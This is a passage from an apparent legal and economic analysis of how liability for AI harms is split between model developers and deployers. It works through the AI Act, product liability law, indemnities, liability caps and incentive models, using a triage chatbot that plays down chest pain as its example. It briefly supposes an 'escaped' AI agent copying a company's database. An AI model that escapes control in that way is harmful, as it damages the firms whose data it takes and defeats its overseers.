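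The administration still prefers existing liability law to new rules, though Eastland reports that President Trump also wants the Justice Department to intervene if models get out of control. On October 9 his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not. None of this determines which firm owes what to an injured person. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley, who wants new regulation, as at odds with the White House and much of his party.

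Congress could also weaken state laws. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte produced a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The final wording would determine whether such a law would override a courtroom rule like AB 316. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027 and have to be reintroduced.

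### When the EU's AI Act turns a deployer into a provider

The EU's AI Act is a safety regulation that authorities enforce with fines, and it gives the patient no claim for damages. But it specifies which firm must follow the safety rules, and a breach of those rules can help the patient in a suit under other law.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the "provider", the firm that develops a system and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

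- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two firms may then agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. A clinic that turns a general chatbot into an assistant for people with chest pain has therefore probably become a provider, with duties to manage risks, test the system and document it. Many clinics would not expect these duties, since they think of themselves as customers.

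The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the clinic necessary information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Separately, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the weights.

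Article 25 therefore differs from a non-delegable duty. It makes the clinic responsible for the system it created and releases the original provider from most of its duties for that system. This is sensible for choices that only the clinic makes, such as which patients the assistant serves, but less sensible for a flaw from training, because the clinic can report the flaw but has no way to repair it.

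The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25, were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses on the Act's list, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Goodwin notes that the EU's institutions reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026.

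The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. These developers must give firms that build on a model enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation ought to cover a known tendency to play down chest pain. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit. Uuk explains that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can demand information and impose fines.

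### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

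The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. A clinic that builds its assistant on a licensed model therefore seems to be the assistant's manufacturer, and the developer makes a component. In variant (c), the patient could claim the whole $1 million from either. The clinic could not reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the developer's flaw, nor could the developer by pointing to the deleted instruction. Neither could use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient.

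Even a careful clinic would be liable. In variant (a), it would have to pay for a flaw in a component it could not have inspected, the opposite of the result in *Davie*. The duty is stricter than the one in *Woodland* because the patient would not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

A clinic that customizes its own assistant takes on a producer's liability that it could have avoided by buying a finished one and using it unchanged. The EU's Court of Justice made this distinction for hospitals under the old directive. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital authority was liable as a producer for a defective fluid that one of its own hospitals had made for flushing donor kidneys. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery in France. The court held that a hospital which merely uses someone else's defective equipment falls outside the directive, though national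 law may still hold it liable.

The main uncertainty for the patient is whether bad advice is a product defect. In *Krone* (2021), a reader followed an inaccurate health tip in an Austrian newspaper and was injured. The Court of Justice held that the tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A developer could argue that the message telling the patient to wait was only information. The better answer is probably that the defect is the software's unsafe handling of chest pain, and the message was a result of that defect.

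The directive also helps patients prove their claims. A patient with a plausible case can ask the court to order a firm to disclose evidence such as test results. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the firm can try to rebut this. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. This second presumption is much like Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

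### How far a developer can rely on its terms of use

Suppose the developer's terms forbid customers from using its model for medical triage, but the clinic does so anyway. The developer says the clinic is responsible.

In Colorado, a developer is liable under section 6-1-1707 only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The list is useful because it covers the developer's conduct as well as its written terms. If the developer's sales staff had promoted the model to clinics for triage, the ban on that use in its terms would not be enough to protect it from liability.

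The AI LEAD Act would give the developer's terms more weight in one respect. Courts would infer the intended use from the target market only if the developer had not specified one, so a written ban could help show that the clinic intentionally misused the system, which would make the clinic liable as if it were a developer. But the ban would not necessarily protect the developer from liability, because its strict liability extends to foreseeable misuse. A developer that knows clinics ignore its ban would struggle to argue that their misuse was unforeseeable.

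Under the EU's AI Act, an original provider that clearly bans the use of its model in clinics has no duty to help the clinic comply. This makes some sense if the developer does not want its model in clinics, but much less if it keeps taking their money. The Product Liability Directive avoids most of the problem by judging a product's safety against its reasonably foreseeable use.

Colorado's test seems the best of these for deciding whether the developer chose a particular use. It would be better if it also counted uses the developer knows about and tolerates, because a developer that monitors its API traffic can usually tell when a customer is running a medical service.

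### The EU dispute over a dropped directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's carelessness led to the AI's harmful output. It had no formula for dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer.

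The European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's home, where the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

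The Product Liability Directive already treats software much like the charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Kokalari's answer has a bigger problem, because the AI Act provides no compensation. The strongest argument for a new law is that some harm is covered by neither text. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, and it excludes purely financial loss and damage to data used for professional purposes. If an escaped agent copied a European company's database, the company would get nothing under the directive. It would have to rely on national law, which might require it to prove that the developer was careless.

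Reviving the 2022 proposal alone would help such a company with proof but would still require fault. Van Sparrentak wants a broader liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, when there may be no deployer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. But only the Commission can formally propose an EU liability law, and Jahangir reports that its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has repeatedly said the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents.

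## Who pays in the end: shared fault, indemnities and liability caps

Most of the rules so far determine whom an injured person can sue. The developer and the deployer can separately agree by contract, before anyone gets hurt, which of them will bear the cost. Under Lord Blackburn's rule from *Dalton v Angus*, which the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Woodland*, a duty-holder may take an indemnity from its contractor but stays liable to the injured person. The clinic's contract with its developer can therefore move the loss from one firm to the other but cannot reduce the patient's claim, though the patient may still not recover in full if the only firm liable for part of the loss can't pay.

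### Splitting $1 million 70/30

In variant (c), the developer ignored a known flaw and the clinic deleted the instruction to refer urgent cases. Suppose now that the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the developer and 30 percent on the clinic.

Under proportionate liability, the patient collects $700,000 from the developer and $300,000 from the clinic. Under joint and several liability, either firm may have to pay the full $1 million and then claim contribution from the other. If the clinic owes a non-delegable duty that covers the developer's work, the patient can collect $1 million from the clinic, which can claim $700,000 from the developer. That duty does not increase the developer's own liability, which stays at $700,000 wherever proportionate liability is the general rule.

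| | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability | Non-delegable duty on the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both firms can pay** | Patient gets $1 million; developer bears $700,000, clinic $300,000 | Same result after contribution | Same result after contribution |
| **Developer has nothing** | Patient gets only $300,000 | Patient gets $1 million, all from the clinic | Patient gets $1 million, all from the clinic |
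| **Contract caps what the developer owes the clinic at $50,000** | No effect, because each firm pays only its own share | Clinic bears $950,000 if the patient collects from it | Clinic bears $950,000 if the patient collects from it |

The cap in the last row binds only the two firms. A clinic that pays the patient $1 million and recovers $50,000 from the developer bears 95 percent of the loss, though it was only 30 percent at fault. The clinic would lose less if the patient collected from the developer instead, but the patient chooses whom to collect from and has no particular reason to spare the clinic.

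Many US states use compromises between these rules. In some, a defendant owes the whole loss only if its own share of fault passes a threshold, often 50 or 51 percent. If fault were split 70/30, the developer would owe the full $1 million and the clinic $300,000. If the developer were insolvent, the claimant could still collect no more than $300,000 from the clinic.

A non-delegable duty might get the patient past the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues quote a Restatement rule that someone liable for another person's tort takes on that person's entire share of fault, even where proportionate liability is the general rule. They also describe a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury put 45 percent of the fault on an employer and 19 percent on its employee. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64 percent, over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several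 liability. Applying the case to the clinic would extend it beyond employees, but the calculation would be the same, adding the developer's 70 percent to the clinic's 30 percent.

Other states spread an insolvent defendant's share over everyone else at fault, including the victim. Suppose the loss is $1 million and the developer is 60 percent at fault and bankrupt, the clinic 30 percent, and the patient 10 percent for not calling an ambulance. The clinic and the patient split the developer's $600,000 share three to one, so the clinic pays $750,000 and the patient bears the remaining $250,000. The patient would have received $900,000 under full joint and several liability and $300,000 under proportionate liability.

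### *Pafburn* and the nine other wrongdoers

In *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* (2024), Australia's highest court, the High Court, considered whether the holder of a non-delegable duty can use proportionate liability to pay less. The owners corporation had sued the builder (Pafburn) and the property company behind the project (Madarina) over defects in a North Sydney apartment building.

In 2020, after a series of scandals over badly built apartments, New South Wales passed a statute that requires anyone who carries out construction work to take reasonable care to avoid economic loss from defects, and bars them from delegating this duty. But both defendants relied on the state's Civil Liability Act, which provides for proportionate liability in claims for economic loss and property damage. They argued that nine other parties were also to blame, including the architect, the certifier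 and the manufacturer of the building's panels, according to Newby, Reisz and colleagues (2024), in *High Court dismisses Pafburn appeal*.

The court rejected this defense by four votes to three, without deciding whether anyone had actually been careless. In Foster (2024), in *HCA on proportionate liability for breach of building duty*, a torts scholar breaks the reasoning into three steps:

1. Under the Civil Liability Act, proportionate liability does not cut down vicarious liability. Otherwise an employer could avoid paying for an employee's carelessness by pointing to the employee.
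2. The same Act treats liability under a non-delegable duty as if it were vicarious.
3. The construction statute creates a non-delegable duty, so its holder has to pay for the carelessness of everyone to whom it entrusted the work.

The majority put the duty-holder's proportion of that liability at "necessarily 100%".

Justices Gordon, Edelman and Steward dissented. They read the statute as requiring people to be careful in the work they do themselves or through an agent, and thought that a ban on delegating this duty did not turn it into a duty to ensure that subcontractors are careful. According to Bell (2025), in *Statutory duties of care for construction work*, they also thought it would be an "odd result" if a main contractor were personally liable, perhaps even criminally, for the carelessness of a specialist it had "reasonably chosen" and whose field it did not understand.

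A clinic's lawyers could make the same complaint about a developer's training methods. The usual answer is that the duty-holder can recover from the specialist, and Bell expects builders to bring more such claims after *Pafburn*. But this answer depends on how much the duty-holder can actually recover. The result is not very odd for a builder with solvent subcontractors and ordinary contracts, but the dissenters' objection has some force for a clinic that can recover no more than $50,000.

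Foster still thinks the majority was right, because Parliament is unlikely to have intended that apartment owners should have to pursue several businesses to be fully compensated. The patient has a stronger claim to that protection, since apartment owners can hire a surveyor to find out who did what.

Bell contrasts *Pafburn* with litigation over the Lacrosse building in Melbourne, where combustible cladding had caught fire. The builder was in effect fully liable to the apartment owners, but it could pass 97 percent of the cost to its consultants under Victoria's proportionate liability scheme. The occupant who had carelessly started the fire was responsible for the remaining 3 percent. Victoria had no equivalent of the New South Wales duty, and the builder had taken reasonable care in leaving the choice of cladding to the consultants.

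*Pafburn* would not change much for the patient with chest pain. The New South Wales scheme does not apply to personal injury claims, so the patient could already collect in full from either firm there. The decision matters more for financial harm, such as when a firm has undertaken to give careful financial advice and its AI supplier gets the advice wrong. The majority also relied on the provision that treats non-delegable duties as vicarious liability, and Australia's proportionate liability statutes are not uniform. A legislature that wants this result for AI would be safer stating it in legislation than relying on a decision that depended on a single judge's vote.

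The majority also left open whether parties that don't delegate can ask to pay only their own share. Newby and colleagues think certifiers and most engineers may be able to, and they raise the case of the panel manufacturer, which neither defendant had hired. The developer of a foundation model is in a similar position. A legislature that copied the New South Wales scheme might therefore make the deployer pay everything but let the developer limit its liability to $700,000.

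The construction statute offers some protection against companies with no assets. Bell reports that in *Kazzi v KR Properties* the New South Wales Court of Appeal held a builder's sole director personally liable for how he had supervised the work. A similar rule would help a patient whose clinic had bought its AI assistant from a start-up that has since failed, but only if someone at the start-up had personally been careless and could pay damages.

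### What developers' standard terms provide

Blackburn assumed that the duty-holder would take an indemnity from its contractor. Under developers' standard terms, the contractor takes one from the duty-holder.

In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that their authorized use of its models infringes intellectual property, but it makes no such promise about injuries. It supplies the service "as is", and the customer must judge whether the answers suit its purpose, "including where human review is appropriate". The terms cap each side's liability to the other at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months", even for claims of negligence or strict product liability.

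A clinic that spends $50,000 a year on the API would therefore have the cap in the example, and a small clinic would probably spend much less. A clinic might not recover even the capped amount, because the terms also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and the developer could argue that the clinic's payment to a patient is such a loss. The clinic could argue that contribution is a right given by law and falls outside the contract's limits, but that argument is difficult because the wording covers any damages "arising out of or related to" the terms.

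Because this cap protects both firms, the loss may stay with whichever one the patient collects from. If the developer pays the whole $1 million, the cap could also reduce its $300,000 claim against the clinic to $50,000.

An indemnity can undo that symmetry, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to their own or their users' inputs, or to use that violates its usage policy. The clinic's system prompt and the patient's message are both inputs, so a developer with these terms could argue that the clinic must cover the entire claim. The clause makes exceptions for the developer's fraud, willful misconduct, violations of law and breaches of the agreement, but does not mention its negligence. Courts usually want clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's negligence, and the clinic would have a good case that general language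 about inputs is not clear enough to cover the developer's 70 percent share.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had a wider indemnity and a weaker cap. (ConductAtlas (2026) lists a newer version that took effect in January 2026.) The customer had to cover claims related to any application it built on OpenAI's service, which would plainly include a triage assistant. OpenAI's liability was capped at what the customer had paid over twelve months, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent. If OpenAI ignored test results showing that the model understated the seriousness of chest pain, that might count as gross negligence, and the clinic could then claim its full $700,000.

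Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, the company's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating patients. The terms also require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to exercise independent professional judgment about patients and not rely mainly on the model. The first provision would weaken a clinic's claim for reimbursement from OpenAI if the clinic had let an assistant built on OpenAI's models answer patients at night without staff involved. It would carry less weight against a claim by the patient, particularly if OpenAI knew what the clinic was doing.

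Both companies' contracts require arbitration of disputes with customers. The patient did not agree to arbitrate and can go to court, so the clinic may have to defend itself before a jury and then bring its claim against the developer to a private arbitrator, who might divide the fault differently. If the arbitrator assigned only 40 percent of the fault to the developer, the clinic would recover $400,000 at most, even without a cap.

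Terms like these seem to be common. *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (Loring and Sevener, 2025) cites a study in which 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability and only 17 percent promised that their product complied with regulations. It does not name the study, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. It advises customers to ask for equal caps, audit rights and an indemnity against bias claims. A large hospital group might get some of these, but a small clinic that accepts the terms online almost certainly won't.

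### Whether insurance fills the gap

A clinic facing a $950,000 loss would turn to its insurer. Loring and Sevener warn that discrimination claims over biased algorithms fit poorly into cyber, professional and general liability policies, and recommend asking for specific AI cover.

Some insurers have moved to exclude the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many US insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage, as well as for claims such as defamation. A claim over careless triage would more often fall under the clinic's malpractice policy, so the clinic needs to read that policy too. But since 2025 the start-up Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected.

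Even a generous insurance policy does not remove the cap. An insurer that pays on the clinic's behalf generally takes over the clinic's rights against the developer, subject to the same limits, including the cap.

### The percentages come from jurors

All of these sums depend on how a jury divides the fault. In the mock-juror experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 190 participants passed the attention checks in both of their scenarios, and 69 of them (36 percent) at first assigned some fault to the AI itself. When the researchers no longer allowed that answer, participants moved some of the blame to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI.

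The range is wide because the researchers counted in two ways. Suppose a participant first gives the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. The higher figure counts any response in which the victim's or the user's share then rises noticeably. The lower figure counts only those in which it rises by more than its proportional part of the AI's 15 percent. The lower figure is better evidence that people single out victims and users, because it excludes responses that scale up everyone's share in proportion.

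One participant who started with those numbers ended with 25 percent for the victim, 30 percent for the deployer and 45 percent for the user. That change would reduce the victim's damages on a $1 million loss by $150,000. The deployer's share also fell, although there was more fault to distribute.

In the experiment's health scenario, an AI system wrote a weight-loss plan for a man with earlier kidney problems. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they put an average of 64 percent of the fault on the man. He would recover nothing in a state that bars claims by victims who are at least half to blame. But he had ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor, whereas the patient with chest pain did what the assistant said, so a jury would probably blame the patient less.

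The researchers propose joint and several liability for firms and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Their experiment gives some reassurance to critics who might expect jurors to invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim can collect everything from it. When participants learned about rules with fault thresholds, only 10 of 258 responses crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. But joint and several liability does not help victims who are assigned the blame themselves, and in 24 percent of the responses that had blamed the AI, the extra blame went to the victim alone.

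The experiment's main limitation here is that it did not separate developers from deployers. The researchers reason that both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate who bears the risk, and give Microsoft's use of an OpenAI model as an example. Unlike Microsoft, a small clinic that accepts standard terms online has no chance to negotiate.

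## How each division of liability changes the incentive to take care

A firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it, so the division of liability affects how many people get hurt as well as who compensates them. Economists usually start from a result that goes back to Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost*. If a developer and a deployer can both pay the damages, and can bargain over and check each other's precautions at little cost, they will take much the same precautions whichever of them the law holds liable, because the liable firm will pay the other to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

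Many AI firms don't meet these conditions. Some start-ups could not pay for a serious accident, a developer cannot easily see what thousands of customers do, and a small clinic accepts its developer's terms online without negotiating.

### A $100 million accident

Suppose a clinic chain's triage assistant could fail one weekend and tell a hundred patients with heart attacks to wait, causing $1 million of harm to each. Without precautions, the chance of this is 10 percent. The developer can cut the chance by four percentage points if it spends $1 million on better training and testing. The clinic chain, as deployer, can cut it by three points if it spends $500,000 on nurses to check the answers. The expected harm is the $100 million loss multiplied by its chance.

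| Who takes care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $10 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Developer only | 6% | $6 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| Deployer only | 7% | $7 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Both | 3% | $3 million | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |

If the deployer alone is strictly liable and can pay, it hires the nurses, because they cost $500,000 and save it $3 million on average. The developer owes nothing, so it has no reason to spend its $1 million on care. If the two firms make no contract about care, the total cost is $7.5 million.

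A contract would improve on that. The developer's care would save the deployer another $4 million, so the deployer would gain by paying the developer anything between $1 million and $4 million to provide it. If the law made the developer liable instead, the developer would gain by paying for the nurses. Both firms would take care whichever one was liable, and only the price of access would change.

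*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the same result with a much more detailed model, in which one developer sells access to several competing firms. When the law moves part of a fixed liability from those firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to cover what it now owes, and safety spending and profits stay the same. But this version of the model assumes that the developer and each customer negotiate the customer's safety spending along with the fee, and that nobody runs out of money. These are Coase's conditions, so the result confirms his logic where they hold but doesn't show how often AI firms meet them.

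Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that developers and deployers will bargain as the theory predicts. Experiments have found that people often fail to make the predicted trades, and it is hard to bargain over a risk when neither side can predict how the system will behave. In the best-known experiments, students traded mugs and pens, which is weak evidence about how companies with lawyers bargain. Unpredictability is a more serious objection, because a clinic that doesn't know its model plays down chest pain will not offer to pay for a fix.

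### When the deployer has only $5 million

In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell analyzed what he called the judgment-proof problem. An injurer that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will ignore the part it cannot pay. If the clinic chain has $5 million in assets, it can lose no more than that. Cutting the chance of an accident by three percentage points is worth only $150,000 to the chain, but the nurses still cost $500,000, so it does not hire them. The developer still owes nothing, and the total cost rises to $10 million, of which the patients bear $9.5 million. The chain would need almost $17 million in assets before hiring the nurses was worthwhile for it.

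Bargaining does not help here, because both precautions together would cost the two firms $1.5 million and save the chain $350,000. Most of the loss falls on patients, who have no part in the negotiation.

The system that Dean Ball proposes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional would face this difficulty. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent, with terms that depend on the risk, and developers that took part would get a shield against tort claims. One reader objected that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for bystanders, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. Those terms would then have to provide the protection that tort law provides now, and a deployer with $5 million could not honor them unless the developer or an insurer backed it.

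Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes studied the same problem for employers in the early 1980s. Few employees could pay for a serious accident, so suing only the employee gives employees too little incentive to prevent one. An employer that is also liable can use training, pay and dismissal to make its staff more careful, at least if it can see how carefully they work. Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod extended the argument to contractors in 2005. They pointed out that the usual contractor rule gives firms an incentive to hire contractors who cannot pay, and to leave them unsupervised. A hospital group has this incentive if it buys its triage service from a start-up and owes nothing for the start-up's mistakes.

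### The developer as gatekeeper

Joint and several liability could make a solvent developer liable for the $95 million that the clinic chain cannot pay. The developer would then take care, because its own care costs $1 million and saves it $3.8 million, and the total would fall to $7 million.

The developer also has a reason to want the nurses, because they would save it $2.85 million. The chain would spend $500,000 on them and reduce its own expected loss by $150,000, for a net cost of $350,000. The developer can therefore make the nurses a condition of access, take $400,000 off its fee, and still gain about $2.45 million. Both firms take care, and the total is $4.5 million. If the law treated this condition as control and held the developer liable because of it, that would discourage the supervision on which the arrangement depends.

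This works well only if the developer bears enough of the loss. If it owed only $15 million, it would still gain $450,000 from the nurses, enough to cover the chain's $350,000. But its own training and testing would cost $1 million and save it just $600,000, so it would skip them even while policing its customer.

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes from Shavell's work that if several parties can each reduce a risk, a party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in reducing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability for an error, but whoever designed the faulty memory that caused the error is not.

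Gatekeeping also depends on whether competing developers can pay damages. If every developer is liable and can pay, they all have the same reason to insist on nurses. But a developer with few assets could win customers like the chain by offering access without conditions. Lawmakers who rely on gatekeepers would probably have to require developers to hold insurance or capital as well.

### When the developer cannot check, or cannot withdraw the model

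A condition of access does little if nobody can tell whether the customer meets it. The clinic chain could promise to hire nurses, take the lower fee, and not hire them. An indemnity would not deter it, because a firm with $5 million can pay at most $5 million. Without the nurses, the total returns to $7 million.

The developer has several ways to respond:

- **Auditing.** It would be worth spending up to about $2.5 million to make sure the nurses are there.
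- **Insurance.** The developer could require the chain to carry enough cover for the whole loss. This helps if the insurer inspects the chain and charges careless customers more. If every customer pays the same premium, insurance compensates patients but does little to prevent accidents.
- **Building the precaution in.** The developer could add an automatic referral for chest pain that customers cannot switch off. It would then have no need to observe the chain's behavior at all.

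A developer that publishes its weights cannot reliably use any of these. It can still build in safeguards before release, but Williams and colleagues warn that later changes can undo them. Its incentive to take care may also be weaker because a downloaded model is harder to trace. If victims could trace the model in only one case in five, the developer's expected liability per accident would fall from $95 million to $19 million. Taking care would then save the developer $760,000 but cost it $1 million, so neither firm would take care.

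Ramakrishnan sees a perverse incentive in this, because a developer could choose the riskier kind of release partly to make itself harder to sue. Negligence law provides some counterweight, since a jury could find the choice itself careless, but strict liability has no equivalent. In Tsoy's model, total safety spending is generally lower when firms build on an open model instead of a developer's service, because no developer is making improvements that benefit all its customers at once.

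Williams and colleagues expect that some regulation requiring developers to control what their customers do will be necessary, but they warn that it could make developers too restrictive. A developer facing $95 million in liability might refuse to serve any small clinics, even ones that would have used the model safely.

### What changes under negligence

Suppose instead that each firm pays only if it was careless, and that courts judge care perfectly. If both firms are solvent, both take care. If the developer is careful, a deployer that skips the nurses faces a 6 percent chance of owing $100 million, or $6 million on average, which it can avoid by spending $500,000.

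Negligence can also work better than strict liability for a deployer with limited funds. Under strict liability, hiring the nurses cuts a $10 million clinic chain's chance of losing everything from 6 to 3 percent. That reduction is worth $300,000 to the chain, which is less than the nurses cost. Under negligence, hiring them removes the chain's liability completely, which is worth $600,000, so it hires them.

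But a careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it loses its reason to act as gatekeeper. If the chain has only $5 million, skipping the nurses costs it $300,000 on average, which is less than their wages. Only the developer takes care, and the total is $7 million. Courts could restore the developer's reason to act as gatekeeper by holding that a careful developer would have checked its customers.

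A non-delegable duty restores the incentive to take care for whichever firm owes it. A hospital group that is liable for its supplier's carelessness has a reason to inspect the supplier, demand insurance and avoid start-ups that could not pay damages. The developer has no such reason to inspect the hospital, because it owes no non-delegable duty. The doctrine is therefore most useful when the deployer is the richer firm.

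Developers can be judgment-proof too if the accident is bad enough, and Ramakrishnan argues that negligence then gives them better incentives than strict liability. He imagines a developer worth $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. An advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 percent risk, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 percent risk. The comprehensive program would be best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

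Under strict liability, this developer would stop at the basic program, because the advanced one would cost $40 million more and reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million. Negligence could lead it to take more care. If courts required the advanced program, the developer would spend the extra $40 million to escape an expected loss of $50 million. But courts could not get still more care by requiring the comprehensive program, because a purely self-interested developer would refuse to spend an extra $190 million to escape the same $50 million. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the better programs, but his figures support this only for the advanced one.

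A developer already facing ruin is harder still to deter. Ramakrishnan warns that it might take even larger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive the first lawsuit.

### Rules that let the other firm relax

One firm's precautions can also lead the other to take less care. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a developer and an adapting firm that agree how to share revenue and then invest in the same product, with the developer investing first. It finds that some adapting firms improve the product, some sell it without further work, and some decline to take part. The analysis leaves out accidents and liability, but it explains why a developer pays attention to what its customers will do once its own work is finished.

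A later version of the model, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari 2025), adds a legal minimum for safety. In a simple case where the two firms share revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer brings the product to a safety level of 0.25 and the adapting firm raises it to 0.50. If the law then requires the adapting firm to reach 0.49, the developer cuts its own investment to zero, because its customer now has to do the work. The adapting firm does just enough to comply, so safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and the adapting firm loses almost all of its profit.

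Setting minimums for both firms works much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the adapting firm must reach 1, final safety doubles and both firms earn more than without regulation. Each had been holding back because it paid the full cost of its own effort but received only half of the extra revenue, and the law lets each rely on the other to do its part.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for customers never reduces the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler way Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. The backfiring effect in the example is also tiny, and it disappears if the minimum is at least as high as the safety level the firms would have chosen anyway. The backfiring result is best read as a warning against weak rules aimed only at deployers. Both models study minimum standards, which resemble a regulator's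 rule or a court's standard of care more than a claim for damages.

Herbosch also wants both developer and deployer to face liability, but for a different reason. A patient who does not know that a doctor is using AI can do nothing to avoid the harm, so leaving the loss with the patient prevents no accidents. For claims by such victims, Herbosch would apply a strict rule to the developer of a complex system and a flexible one to the deployer. The more the developer had told the deployer about the system's limits, the more care the deployer would have to take.

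This gives developers a good reason to explain their systems. It could also encourage them to send deployers hundreds of pages of warnings, and discourage deployers from reading them. A court applying Herbosch's rule should therefore ask what a reasonable clinic could have learned from the documents, and give a developer little credit for a warning that was hard to find.

### How much AI gets used

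Liability affects how carefully firms use AI and also whether they use it at all, which economists call the activity level. Suppose the triage service is worth $4 million to the two firms. Even if both take care, it costs $4.5 million, made up of $1.5 million in precautions and $3 million in expected harm to patients, so it should not run. Strict liability would stop it if the firms could pay the damages. Under negligence, careful firms pay only for the precautions, so they run the service and patients bear the expected harm.

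A judgment-proof deployer has even less incentive to take care. If it alone is liable and has $5 million in assets, it expects to pay only $500,000 for accidents. It would therefore gain from offering a careless service that is worth $1 million to it but costs society as a whole $10 million.

Weil, who favors strict liability for AI, argues that negligence cannot deal with harmful behavior that nobody knows how to prevent, because courts would consider only precautions and could not identify one that was missing. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious risk can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, under which a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

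That is a good answer for a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but it is less convincing for thousands of ordinary deployments that each add a little risk. Ramakrishnan himself gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians for little benefit, but few judges would let a jury call the trip negligent. The case of one more clinic using a popular model for a marginal purpose seems similar.

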